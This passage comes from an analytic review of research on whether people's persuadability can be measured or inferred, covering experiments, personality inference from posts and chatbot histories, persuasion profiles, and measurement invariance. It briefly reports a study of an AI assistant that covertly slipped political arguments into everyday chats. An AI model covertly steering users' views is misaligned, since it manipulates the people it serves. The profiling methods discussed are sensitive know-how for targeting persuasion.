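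A causal forest searches directly for groups with different effects. It draws a random part of the sample and divides it into two halves. In one half, it tries many ways of splitting people, such as under and over 40, and keeps the split that produces the largest difference in treatment effect. It splits the resulting groups in the same way until they are small, which completes one tree. The other half is then sorted by the same splits, and only the people in that half are used to estimate the effects. After growing thousands of trees on different parts of the sample, the forest estimates the effect for a new person from the participants who most often end up in the same group as that person.

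Honest splitting means using one half of the data to choose groups and the other half to estimate their effects. Suppose a message moves everybody by 5 points and a researcher compares twenty groups, each with a standard error of 3 points. The largest of the twenty estimates will average nearly 11 points through luck alone, making that group look twice as persuadable as everyone else. In fresh data, the same group's estimate will average 5 points.

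Honest splitting guards against false discoveries, but it doesn't make up for a small sample. Suppose a message has an average effect of 5 points on ratings with a standard deviation of 20. If 500 people take part and half of them get the message, the standard error is about 1.8 points, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the sample is then divided into two groups of 250, the effect in each group has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 3.6, twice the original figure. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting a 5-point difference between the groups with the same 80% chance takes four times as many people, or 2,000. Detecting a more realistic difference of 2.5 points takes 8,000, or about 22,000 if one group makes up only a tenth of the sample.

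Many null results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether people's trust in AI models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, political interest or range of news sources changed how far a model moved them. None of the five made a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. But a sample the size of its confirmatory one, 1,523 people, split into two equal halves, would reliably detect a difference in persuasion between the halves only if it were about 0.29 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the whole effect of many messages.

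### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has made the most ambitious attempt to settle how much groups differ. Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that almost everyone moves at least slightly in the direction of the information they receive, including people who dislike it. An earlier draft, Coppock (2019), separates a strong version of this thesis from a weak one. The strong version is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock admits is false. The weak version is that there is no backlash, meaning that a message doesn't move one group towards its position and another away from it.

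One of Coppock's experiments used a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. The participants were about 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers and a separate sample of journalists, lawyers and other policy professionals. Among those who hadn't read the article, Republicans favoured a flat tax more than Democrats did, by over 1 point on a seven-point scale among the workers and about 2.5 points among the professionals. The article moved both parties towards the flat tax by half a point to one point. Coppock found the same pattern in his other experiments and in his reanalyses of other people's. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments and again found small effects, whichever party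 the viewer supported.

This is good evidence against the idea that arguments routinely backfire on political opponents, but weaker evidence that groups are equally persuadable. Coppock gives the example of a message that moves Democrats by 3 points and Republicans by 5, and says such differences are rarely politically significant. On a graph, the two lines would look nearly parallel. But a campaign that pays for each message would get two thirds more persuasion for its money from Republicans.

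Five other political scientists discussed the book in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*. John Sides asked whether persuasion was still parallel if one party moved two or three times as far as the other. He also pointed out that opinion outside experiments often diverges by party. Andrew Little replied that this needn't contradict Coppock, because people who respond alike will still drift apart if they see different information. James Druckman noted that the book didn't examine how people differ in their ability and motivation to think about a message, or consider messages written for particular audiences. Several critics also thought real political messages usually reveal which side they come from, and Coppock had deliberately set such group cues aside.

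Even if the parties moved in perfect parallel, individuals could still differ in how much they move. In the example of 3 and 5 points, suppose that one Democrat in ten moves 30 points, one Republican in ten moves 50, and nobody else moves. The party averages are still 3 and 5, yet party accounts for less than 1% of the variation in individual effects. Small differences between parties, age groups and levels of education show that these characteristics are poor guides to who is persuadable, but not that everyone is about equally persuadable or that nobody moves backwards. The people who move might share some characteristic that nobody measured, or there might be no such characteristic, and who moves might depend on the day.

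### Choices that change who looks persuadable

The same conversation can seem to persuade someone or to backfire, depending on what the researcher measures. Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle argues at Thanksgiving for a wall on the Mexican border. In this invented example, the conversation lowers the progressive's support for the wall by 1 point, raises support for other border spending by 5 points, and lowers liking for the uncle by 82 points. A researcher therefore has to choose the outcome before deciding who resisted. Wording can also matter. If every message argues for agreeing with a statement, people who tend to agree with anything will look persuadable, so the messages should argue for disagreeing with half the statements.

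People near the end of a scale have little room to move towards it. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, confidence in the AI's answer rose by 53 points when the AI had argued against the student's view, and fell by 8 when the student already agreed. Scales with end points can also make groups that respond alike look different. If a message raises everyone's odds of saying yes by half, a group that starts at 50% goes to 60%, while a group that starts at 90% goes only to 93%. The first group looks about three times as persuadable when the change is measured in percentage points, even though both groups' odds rose by the same proportion.

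Starting positions cause another problem when the AI always argues against a person's first answer, as it did in the study by Moore and colleagues. Suppose true opinions average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and each report includes random error with a standard deviation of 10. People who report 80 have a true opinion of about 74 on average, because some of them reported a number above their true opinion. Their second answers will also average about 74 even if nobody has said anything to them, and the 6-point drop will look like persuasion. Moore and colleagues could allow for this because their control group rated the same kinds of statements while discussing something else.

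Delay can reverse which of two groups is more persuadable. Coppock estimates that effects fall to between a third and a half of their original size within ten days. If one group moves 12 points and keeps 3, while another moves 8 and keeps 4, the first group is more persuadable on the day but less persuadable later. Measuring lasting change means contacting people again, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment that followed 375 people with misconceptions about psychology for two months after an AI conversation or a textbook correction. One of its checks gives extra weight to remaining participants who resemble those who dropped out.

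The setting can matter more than any of these choices. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with an AI in a survey moved people 0.36 standard deviations against their initial view, while eight weeks with an assistant that tried to slip arguments about universal basic income into everyday chats had little effect. One likely reason is that the subject seldom came up. Economic problems, which gave the assistant a natural opening, featured in only 1.8% of conversations.

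## Can persuadability be read from what people write and do?

Questionnaires and experiments both depend on people taking part. Posts, likes and purchases are recorded anyway, so anyone who could infer persuadability from them could score millions of people without asking them anything. Most researchers have used this data to estimate people's personality traits, then assumed that the traits show how easily those people change their minds. A smaller number have instead recorded how each person responds to different kinds of message.

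### From traces to a trait score

Trait inference starts with people who have supplied both their traces and their answers to a personality questionnaire. Researchers turn the traces into numbers, called features, such as how often someone uses each word or whether they have liked a given page. They then fit a statistical model that predicts the questionnaire score from the features. A very simple one might look like this:

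predicted extraversion = a + b₁ × (uses of "party") + b₂ × (uses of "library") + …

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that bring its predictions closest to the questionnaire scores. In any sample, some words will correlate with extraversion by chance, so researchers test the model on people whose data they didn't use for fitting. They then report the correlation, r, between the predicted and questionnaire scores.

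Most of the early data came from Facebook. An app called MyPersonality let users take a proper personality test, see their results and donate their profiles to research. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted personality and other private characteristics from people's likes. Two years later, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that predictions from likes matched people's own questionnaire scores more closely than their friends' ratings did. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (2015), Park, Schwartz and colleagues trained a model to predict personality from the writing of 66,732 Facebook users, then tested it on another 4,824. Its predictions agreed with users' descriptions of themselves and with descriptions by people who knew them, and were stable over six months.

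### Asking a language model instead

Language models can estimate personality from text without researchers first collecting thousands of questionnaires. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) studied 1,000 MyPersonality users who had completed a 100-question test. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate each user from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits, based on the user's last 200 status updates. The ratings' correlations with the questionnaire scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.33 and averaged 0.29, compared with an average of 0.37 for Park's purpose-built model. More text improved accuracy, but 20 updates were enough to achieve much of it.

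A correlation of 0.29 explains about 8% (0.29 squared) of the differences between people's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a persuader who used these ratings to sort people into the more and less extraverted halves would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. That may still be as good as a human judge. Facebook friends of 68 of the users had filled in a ten-question version of the questionnaire about them, and the friends' ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.30 on average. This comparison is rough because it covers so few people, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that likes predict personality better than friends do.

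Accuracy also differed between men and women by some measures. GPT-4's ratings of conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism were further from self-reported scores for men than for women. Both models rated women as more extraverted than men, although the questionnaires showed no such difference, and neither model's ratings reflected the higher neuroticism that women reported. But when Peters and Matz looked at men and women separately, the correlations were not detectably different, so the models could rank women against women about as well as men against men. A campaign that used a single cut-off for everybody would still pick too many women as extraverts.

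Personality ratings can be consistent but inaccurate. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o rate 1,214 Italian users from two years of their Facebook posts. Averaged over several time points, the two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. The combined ratings were also fairly stable over the two years, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.60. But even the best combination of ratings correlated with the users' self-reports at only 0.18 to 0.31. For extraversion, where the models agreed most, the correlation with self-reports was 0.27. Two models trained on much the same text can share the same stereotype of an extravert, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is correct.

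Two other studies found weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used transcripts of 555 interviews with American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. The same people answered a ten-question personality test in the same session. Three models rated their personalities from the transcripts. In the main comparison, the highest correlation between a model's ratings and the test scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness. No other trait had a correlation above 0.15, and Meta's Llama model had correlations of −0.10 for extraversion and neuroticism. Consistency again did not indicate accuracy, since another model, GPT-4o Mini, gave nearly the same trait scores in each of three runs on the interviews.

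Unlike the other studies, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's posts help models predict their personalities. It had GPT-4 and three small open models fill in a 60-question personality test as each of 125 MyPersonality users would, once with the user's posts and once without. The posts didn't consistently help. On a five-point scale, the small model Gemma's average error on openness was 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's error fell from 0.58 to 0.50 with the posts. But its error was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open. It seems to have rated nearly everyone as open, which was a safe guess because the median user scored 4.25 out of 5.

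### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict comes from how the studies score success. Correlation measures whether a model ranks people correctly, while average error measures how far its ratings are from the true scores. A correlation of 0.29 hardly reduces the error at all. Even if the predictions are otherwise perfectly adjusted, the typical error falls only to

√(1 − 0.29²) ≈ 0.96

of what it would be if the model guessed the population average for everybody. Nobody could reliably detect a 4% improvement with 125 users. A language model's ratings aren't perfectly adjusted either. If it rates everyone a point too low on agreeableness, the correlation stays the same but the average error grows. The same posts could therefore produce a clear correlation in one study and no visible benefit in the other.

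A campaign choosing whom to contact needs to rank people, so the correlations are the fairer test for that purpose. Di Cursi and colleagues ask the better question for any use that acts on one person's score. The models were least accurate for people with unusual scores, who are the people a persuader would most want to find.

Questionnaire length also affects the correlations. A shorter test measures a trait less reliably, which multiplies any correlation with it by the square root of the reliability. Peters and Matz used 100 questions and found an average correlation of 0.29, while Marengo and colleagues used ten and found an average of about 0.25. Length alone would account for this gap if traces correlated at 0.31 with a perfectly measured trait and the long and short questionnaires had reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, because the expected correlations would then be 0.29 and 0.24.

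It can't explain why most correlations in the interviews were close to zero. The subject matter is a likelier explanation. Facebook users write about what they like, and their choice of topic is a clue to their personality. The interviewers followed a script about stressful or changing times in people's lives, which probably made calm people sound more anxious and gave sociable people few chances to show their sociability. Questions aimed at personality seem to reveal more about it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 reached correlations of up to 0.44 when it conducted personality interviews itself.

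All of these studies, even the one from 2026, used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may judge people more accurately. But no model can extract information that isn't in the text, and extra text soon stopped helping. In the interview study, whole transcripts gave no higher correlations than excerpts of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and Di Cursi and colleagues found that longer extracts didn't systematically reduce the error.

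### The second link in the chain

Even a good estimate of a trait is useful to a persuader only if the trait predicts persuasion. The 3.9 points per standard deviation that Jones and colleagues found for StP-II correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.1. Suppose a personality trait does equally well, traces reveal the trait at 0.29, and they carry no other information about persuadability. The correlations then multiply:

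0.29 × 0.10 ≈ 0.03.

A correlation of 0.03 explains less than a thousandth of the variation. If the campaign used a predictor this weak to sort people into a more and a less persuadable half, it would place 51% of them correctly.

Suppose a message moves people by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across people. If a campaign knew the message's true effect on each person and wrote only to the most persuadable quarter, it would move them by 11.4 points on average. If it chose that quarter with a questionnaire that correlates at 0.10 with the true effects, the average would be 5.6 points. If it instead estimated the trait from Facebook posts, the average would be 5.2. Using five unrelated traits estimated this way, each contributing equally, would raise the combined correlation to about 0.065 and the average effect to 5.4 points.

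The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that traces predict persuadability only through the trait. Someone's posts might show them changing their mind in arguments or passing on every rumour they see, and these habits could predict persuasion even if no Big Five trait does. Correlations of 0.29 and 0.10 for the two links in the chain allow the correlation between traces and persuadability to be anywhere from about −0.92 to 0.98. Traces could therefore still be useful for predicting persuadability, but accuracy at guessing personality is no evidence that they are.

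To find out, researchers would have to repeat the first step with the outcome of a randomised experiment in place of the questionnaire score, and look for features of what people write and do that go with a larger treatment effect. They would no longer have to infer persuadability from personality, but they would need thousands of participants, as any comparison of conditional effects does.

### Keeping a record of what works on each person

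Maurits Kaptein and several co-authors took another direct approach, the persuasion profile, which is a set of estimates of how well different influence strategies, such as citing experts or pointing to the crowd, are likely to work on one person. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes explicit profiles, which come from questionnaires such as Kaptein's susceptibility scale, from implicit ones, which come from the person's responses over time. An implicit profile requires repeated contact with the person, but no questionnaire or theory of personality.

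A profile of which persuasion strategies work on a person is worth building only if people differ in this way and the differences last. Kaptein and Eckles (2012) tested this in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* with students who rated books. In the first experiment, 179 students saw science-fiction novels with a line explaining why the site had picked each one, such as a claim that it had sold a million copies. Citing experts or popularity raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect of citing popularity was negative for 41% of the students.

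That figure is uncertain because each student saw only two books per strategy, so a student who happened to dislike both bestsellers would appear to be put off by the label. The negative effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for only 13%. Kaptein and Eckles therefore ran a second experiment with 70 students, who visited a mock online bookshop in three sessions about a week apart. The differences between students persisted across sessions, so passing moods couldn't explain them. Because every book carried a persuasive label, this experiment shows that some people reliably respond better to experts than to popularity, but not whether either label puts anyone off. Personality and need for cognition explained only a small part of the differences in both experiments, as one would expect from the weak chain of correlations.

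Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, explain how a system can update a profile, using the example of an office that wants visitors to take the revolving door, which keeps the heat in, instead of the sliding door beside it. A camera recognises each visitor, a screen shows a message, and the system records which door the visitor takes. Let μ be the share of all visitors who comply with the message, n the number of times this visitor has seen it, and k the number of times they complied. M sets how much weight the general figure gets, counted in observations. The estimate for this visitor is

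(k + M × μ) / (n + M).

Suppose an expert's advice works on 70% of visitors and M is 10. The estimate for a new visitor starts at 70%, since nothing else is known about them. If they see the advice ten times and follow it three times, the estimate falls to (3 + 7) / (10 + 10), or 50%. It stays above their own rate of 30% because a rate based on ten observations could easily be low by chance. After 100 viewings and 30 successes, the estimate is 37/110, or 34%, and the 70% average has little effect.

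Kaptein and van Halteren's system keeps an estimate of this kind for each strategy. To choose the next message, it draws a random value from each strategy's plausible range and shows the strategy with the highest draw. If it always showed the strategy with the best estimate so far, a lucky start could fix the choice for good. A strategy that the visitor has seen only twice has a wide range, so it sometimes has the highest draw and gets another trial. One that has failed thirty times has a narrow, low range and is rarely shown again.

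This kind of profile records what people do after seeing a message, but not whether the message caused it, so a visitor who always takes the revolving door will score high on every strategy. The system can correct for this only if it sometimes shows a neutral message and compares the results.

### What happened in the field

Kaptein and van Halteren tried their system on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness programme who wore an activity monitor and had to upload its data. Users who went three or six days without uploading got an email reminder. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions: the standard reminder, one with an appeal to authority that had scored best in a pretest, one with a randomly chosen strategy, and one with a strategy chosen based on the user's profile. A reminder counted as a success if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

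| Version of the reminder | Reminders that succeeded | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Best in pretest | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random strategy | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Chosen by profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The standard reminder had the highest success rate, although the overall differences between versions could have been due to chance. The evidence for profiles is that success fell more slowly with each further email than it did with the standard or pretested version. But people in the standard and pretested groups kept getting the same one or two messages, so the advantage might have come from variety. The random version offered the same variety without any personal fit, and the profiles didn't clearly outperform it (p = 0.13).

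One possible reason is that users got only about nine reminders each, spread over four kinds of message, so each profile had two or three observations per strategy. Kaptein and van Halteren also made the starting estimates deliberately loose. Their chosen variance gives an M of about 1.5, so two chance failures were enough to lower a strategy's estimate sharply. Labelling readers persuadable after one change of answer has the same problem. A fairer trial would need many more messages per person, or a larger M.

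Online shops can provide that many observations. In *Automated adaptive selling*, Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen (2018) ran three field studies with retailers and found that adapting tactics to each customer significantly raised product click rates. McFarland explains in *Selling in the digital age* that the first shop sold bath products, the second sold lingerie and the third ran flash sales. In the first two, the tactic was a short label above the product, such as "best seller". Labels chosen by profile did better than random labels, which did better than none. This is the best evidence that using profiles helps more than just varying the labels, though customers can click without buying and the studies didn't measure sales.

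The evidence for questionnaire-based profiles has weakened since *Adaptive persuasive systems* reported that text messages matched to these profiles reduced snacking more than random ones. In *Persuasive Messages*, Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014) reanalysed the data from the 55 participants who had made at least two diary entries in each week, using a model that allowed for people's different starting levels. Matched messages cut unhealthy snacks by 0.44 a day and random ones by 0.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who got deliberately mismatched messages didn't cut down at all, and did significantly worse than both other groups.

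Mayer and colleagues suggest that repeating even the right appeal becomes boring. If so, a profile may be useful mainly for showing which approaches to avoid, and a persuader who mixes strategies would get most of the benefit without knowing anything about the target. This remains a guess because the three groups had only 16 to 21 people each. A separate, larger literature examines whether messages matched to the Big Five personality traits work any better.

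### Traits or passing states

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* that most of what a piece of writing reveals is temporary, whereas profiles and trait scores assume that people stay much the same. They had GPT-4o score three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different forum, on 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. About 26% of the variation in scores was between people, and the other 74% was between posts by the same person. For example, someone might sound desperate in a forum about depression and composed in one about pensions.

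The 74% includes measurement error as well as mood and situation. Harry and colleagues write each score as the sum of a trait, a state and an error, but their method estimates the state and error together. They extracted features from each post in two ways before GPT-4o scored it, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.06 on the same scale. Taken at face value, this means the two methods share about 6% of what they measure, so most of the supposed state and most of the supposed trait depend on the method.

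Harry and colleagues answer that both methods gave a post's profile a similar overall shape, with an average correlation of 0.71. That could happen if both methods gave almost every post the same outline, with kindness scoring higher than gambling, for example. Harry and colleagues also take the nearly identical split between people and posts on all 26 scales as a sign that it isn't noise. But real characteristics would probably differ more than that, because people's values should change less from one forum to the next than their anxiety does.

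Even if the figure is right, it is compatible with stable traits. A single post with a reliability of 0.27 is a poor guide to someone's character, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, eleven such posts together would reach 0.80. Marengo and colleagues used posts from two years and found moderately stable ratings, because moods cancel out over that many posts. But averaging over 200 posts also hides moods that a persuader could use. Someone who is panicking about money tonight may respond to an offer very differently than usual. A conversation with a chatbot might reveal that panic, since people often talk to chatbots about their current problems.

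The idea that passing states affect persuasion more than stable traits do is still mostly conjecture, because neither Harry's data nor the personality studies measured persuasion. The bookshop experiment is evidence against it, since people's responses to each strategy stayed consistent over three weeks. The experiments with AI advisers fit the idea better, because the best predictors were a student's confidence in a particular answer and the adviser's recent record, which aren't stable traits. A direct test would measure the same people's state just before each of many randomly assigned messages, over several weeks, and compare how much the effect varies within a person with how much it varies between people.

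## Do the measures hold for other people, platforms and countries?

Researchers have developed most measures of persuadability on people who are easy to reach, such as students, Mechanical Turk workers and Facebook users who volunteer for personality tests. A health agency that wants to use one of these measures on pensioners in Lagos could run into three problems. The pensioners differ in makeup from the original sample. They may also understand the questionnaire's statements differently. And if the agency relies on behavioural traces, the words that identified extraverts among American Facebook users may indicate something else in Lagos.

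### When the audience is a different mix of people

A difference in make-up is the easiest of these problems to correct. Suppose a message moves young people by 8 points and old people by 2. In a study whose participants are 80% young, the average effect is

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points.

In an audience that is 30% young, it is

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 points.

Statisticians call this reweighting. In general,

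effect in the target audience = Σ τ(x) p*(x),

where τ(x) is the effect among people with characteristics x, p*(x) is the share of the target audience who have those characteristics, and Σ means adding up over all the groups.

The formula works only if the study randomised the message and the team knows the make-up of the audience. Every group in the audience must also appear in the study, because weighting can't make up for a group that nobody tested. The message, the outcome and the delay before measuring it must be the same in the study and for the audience.

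The hardest assumption to defend is that people who share the characteristics x respond alike in the study and in the audience. Suppose half the old people in the audience would never join an online survey, and the message has no effect on them. The true average is then 3.1 points instead of 3.8, and no one could detect the mistake from the study's data.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the study had 1,000 participants, half of whom got the message, and ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points. The unweighted estimate of 6.8 would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The reweighted estimate of 3.8 would have a standard error of about 2.0 points, because it depends mostly on the 200 older participants. A new study of about 390 people from the target audience would be as precise as the reweighted estimate and would need fewer assumptions.

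If different groups change their views in the same direction and by about the same amount, as Coppock argues, reweighting a sample by age or party won't change the results much. Characteristics that no census records, such as need for cognition or confidence in an opinion, may matter more. Online samples can be unusual in such characteristics too. In *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, Gjurković (2025) found that Reddit users who had posted their personality test results were more open and less extraverted than the general population. A Reddit sample weighted to match a country's age and gender could still have too many people who are open and introverted.

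### When a questionnaire works differently

Even if two groups have the same mix of people, the same score may not mean the same thing in both. Psychologists describe a person's answer to a statement as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

The loading is how much the answer rises as the trait rises, and the intercept is the typical answer of someone at zero on the trait. Tests of measurement invariance check, in three increasingly strict steps, whether the equation relating the answer to the trait is the same in different groups.

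Configural invariance means that the same statements belong to the same traits in each group. Kaptein's scale had problems at this level when Vargheese and colleagues tested it. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, so an extra point on the scale reflects the same difference in the trait in every group. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too, so people with the same level of the trait get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to.

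A campaign that uses a single cut-off needs scalar invariance. Suppose it contacts everyone who scores above a level that 20% of its original sample exceeded. People in a second group are just as persuadable, but they are less embarrassed to admit buying brands that others will approve of. If this raises their scores by 0.3 standard deviations and scores follow a bell curve, about 29% of them will exceed the cut-off. If the audience is split equally between the two groups, about 60% of the people the campaign contacts will come from the second group, even though the groups are equally persuadable.

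Tang, Lam and Garrett (2024), in *Validation of the brief version of the Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale*, ran these tests on the 30-item StP-II, which has three statements for each of ten subscales. They used answers from 1,287 Canadians aged 16 and over, who had filled in the scale as part of a survey about alternative health practices. They first fitted a model that let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then forced the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well. If the groups differ, each restriction should make the model fit noticeably worse.

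Forcing the loadings to be equal across three age groups, and between men and women, left the main index of fit unchanged. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered it by only 0.003, and the usual limit is a drop of 0.010. A stricter significance test did detect differences in intercepts by both age and gender. Tang and colleagues followed standard practice in giving that test little weight, because it picks up trivial differences in large samples. A team using a cut-off score would still want to know how many points those differences add to a score.

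The Canadian data are also evidence against adding the ten subscales into one score for persuadability. A model with a single general factor behind the ten traits fitted significantly worse than one with ten separate, correlated traits. Most correlations between subscales were below 0.4, and the one between lacking self-control and wanting to be consistent was about zero.

Age groups differed on nine of the ten traits, and younger people generally scored higher. The gap in social influence between people under 35 and people over 54 was about two thirds of a standard deviation. Men scored higher than women on five traits, mostly to do with risk and impulsiveness. Tang and colleagues conclude that younger adults are more susceptible to fraudsters' persuasion techniques, but this goes further than their evidence. Invariance shows only that the scale measures the same traits in young and old.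 Testing the conclusion would require trying to persuade both groups and checking that the traits predict the result equally well. The researchers say that the scale needs testing against outside criteria.

They also excluded the 205 people who had answered in French, so the result doesn't cover French, Canada's other official language. Related scales have done less well elsewhere. *Testing the latent structure, factorial equivalence, and external correlates*, a study of a short self-control scale in Spain, found only partial scalar invariance across age and gender, meaning that some intercepts differed between groups.

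Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement Invariance of the Resistance to Peer Influence Scale*, got the same partial result with 3,771 students in China, Canada and Tanzania. Chinese boys scored highest on resistance to their peers and Canadian boys lowest. But the Chinese students were 16 on average and the Canadians 12, so the gap may reflect age more than country.

### When the same words mean something else

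Behavioural traces, such as posts, can mean different things on different platforms, even for the same people. *Understanding and Measuring Psychological Stress Using Social Media* (2018) studied 601 people who filled in a stress questionnaire and shared both their Facebook and Twitter posts. Their Facebook posts predicted their stress better than their tweets did. Because the same people wrote both, the difference must come from what they post on each platform, not from who uses it.

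Rieman, Jaidka and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation from User-level Facebook Models to County-level Twitter Predictions*, show that a model can fail when it is applied to another platform. Their model predicted the Big Five personality traits from the words of 65,896 Facebook users. They applied it to over 150 million tweets to estimate the average personality of each American county. Some counties came out more than ten standard deviations from the mean, which is absurd for an average over many people.

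The cause was local vocabulary. On Facebook, people who write "jazz" tend to be open to experience, but in Salt Lake City the word often refers to the basketball team. Venango County in Pennsylvania got one of the lowest openness scores in the country because the lyrics of an Indonesian song were circulating there.

Rieman and colleagues corrected the word counts without changing the model. For each word, they took the 5% of counties that used it most and replaced those counties' figures with the national average. Then they gave every county the Facebook average for words that were more than about nine times as common on one platform as on the other, such as the "rt" that marks a retweet, so that counties no longer differed on these words.

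After the correction, the extreme scores disappeared. The correlation between the estimates and state survey averages rose from 0.47 to 0.69 for openness. It rose only slightly for the other four traits. For conscientiousness it went from 0.08 to 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero with at most 50 states. CORAL, a standard adaptation method, did worse than no correction on four of the five traits.

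A model can also fail on a new audience because it was tracking something other than the trait, such as age or gender. In Gjurković's Reddit data, models predicted gender with over 90% accuracy and age with correlations of up to 0.7, but the Big Five with correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4. Gjurković warns that a model may treat young people's slang and short sentences as signs of low conscientiousness, or women's more emotional vocabulary as a sign of neuroticism. Such a model can look accurate in a sample of mixed ages, because age and personality are related. If a campaign then uses it on an audience of 20-year-olds, it may predict poorly because age no longer varies.

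### What a ChatGPT history gives away

A large language model is less likely to make the Salt Lake City mistake, because it can use the rest of a sentence to tell a basketball team from a style of music, but it makes assumptions of its own. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. They wanted to know what a model could still infer about people once their statements about themselves were removed.

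An open model, Llama 3.3, classed 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, most often about jobs and education, daily habits, or mood and personality. The median user had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history. These figures may overstate how much people revealed, because the model was instructed to assume that people were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise.

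Zaman and Garimella then used Llama to delete the messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or background. This would remove a message in which someone calls herself a single mother but keep a question about repaying a loan. Llama then guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of a group's members the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group, and has a maximum of 1.

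| | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Most of the information about country and gender was already in the first 5% of a history. The country result may be less surprising because Brazilians often write in Portuguese and the histories may still have contained place names. The paper's introduction describes removing place names, but its methods section uses that step only to count disclosures.

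The errors matter more for anyone using such guesses on a new audience. Llama correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It found the right country for 95% of Indians, 81% of Brazilians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. When it named a country outside these four, it was the United States or Britain 91% of the time. Judging from the published figures, it also wrongly labelled about 60 people as Indian.

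Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical questions with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with youth. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but the errors are the kind these stereotypes would produce. Peters and Matz similarly found that GPT models overestimated women's extraversion.

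This undermines reweighting if a campaign has to guess the make-up of its audience, although none of it measures persuadability. With the same error rates, an audience that was half female would look about 29% female, and one with many older people would appear to have no one over 45.

A group of 212 Indian participants also gave the researchers their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. Llama's F1 scores on each source were:

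| | Age bracket | Gender | Religion | Education | Income | Voting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

With only 212 people, gaps of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. The gender scores also overstate the model's ability, because 174 of the people were men and guessing "man" every time would score 0.74. Still, the best source for one characteristic was often not the best for another. People might use a search engine to ask about a religious festival and a chatbot to discuss their coursework. A profiling method that works on search histories therefore needs testing again before anyone applies it to conversations.

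Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. A team would have to check that on its own audience rather than rely on an overall score, because the model fails to identify half the women despite scoring 0.76 overall for gender.

### From paid participants to the public

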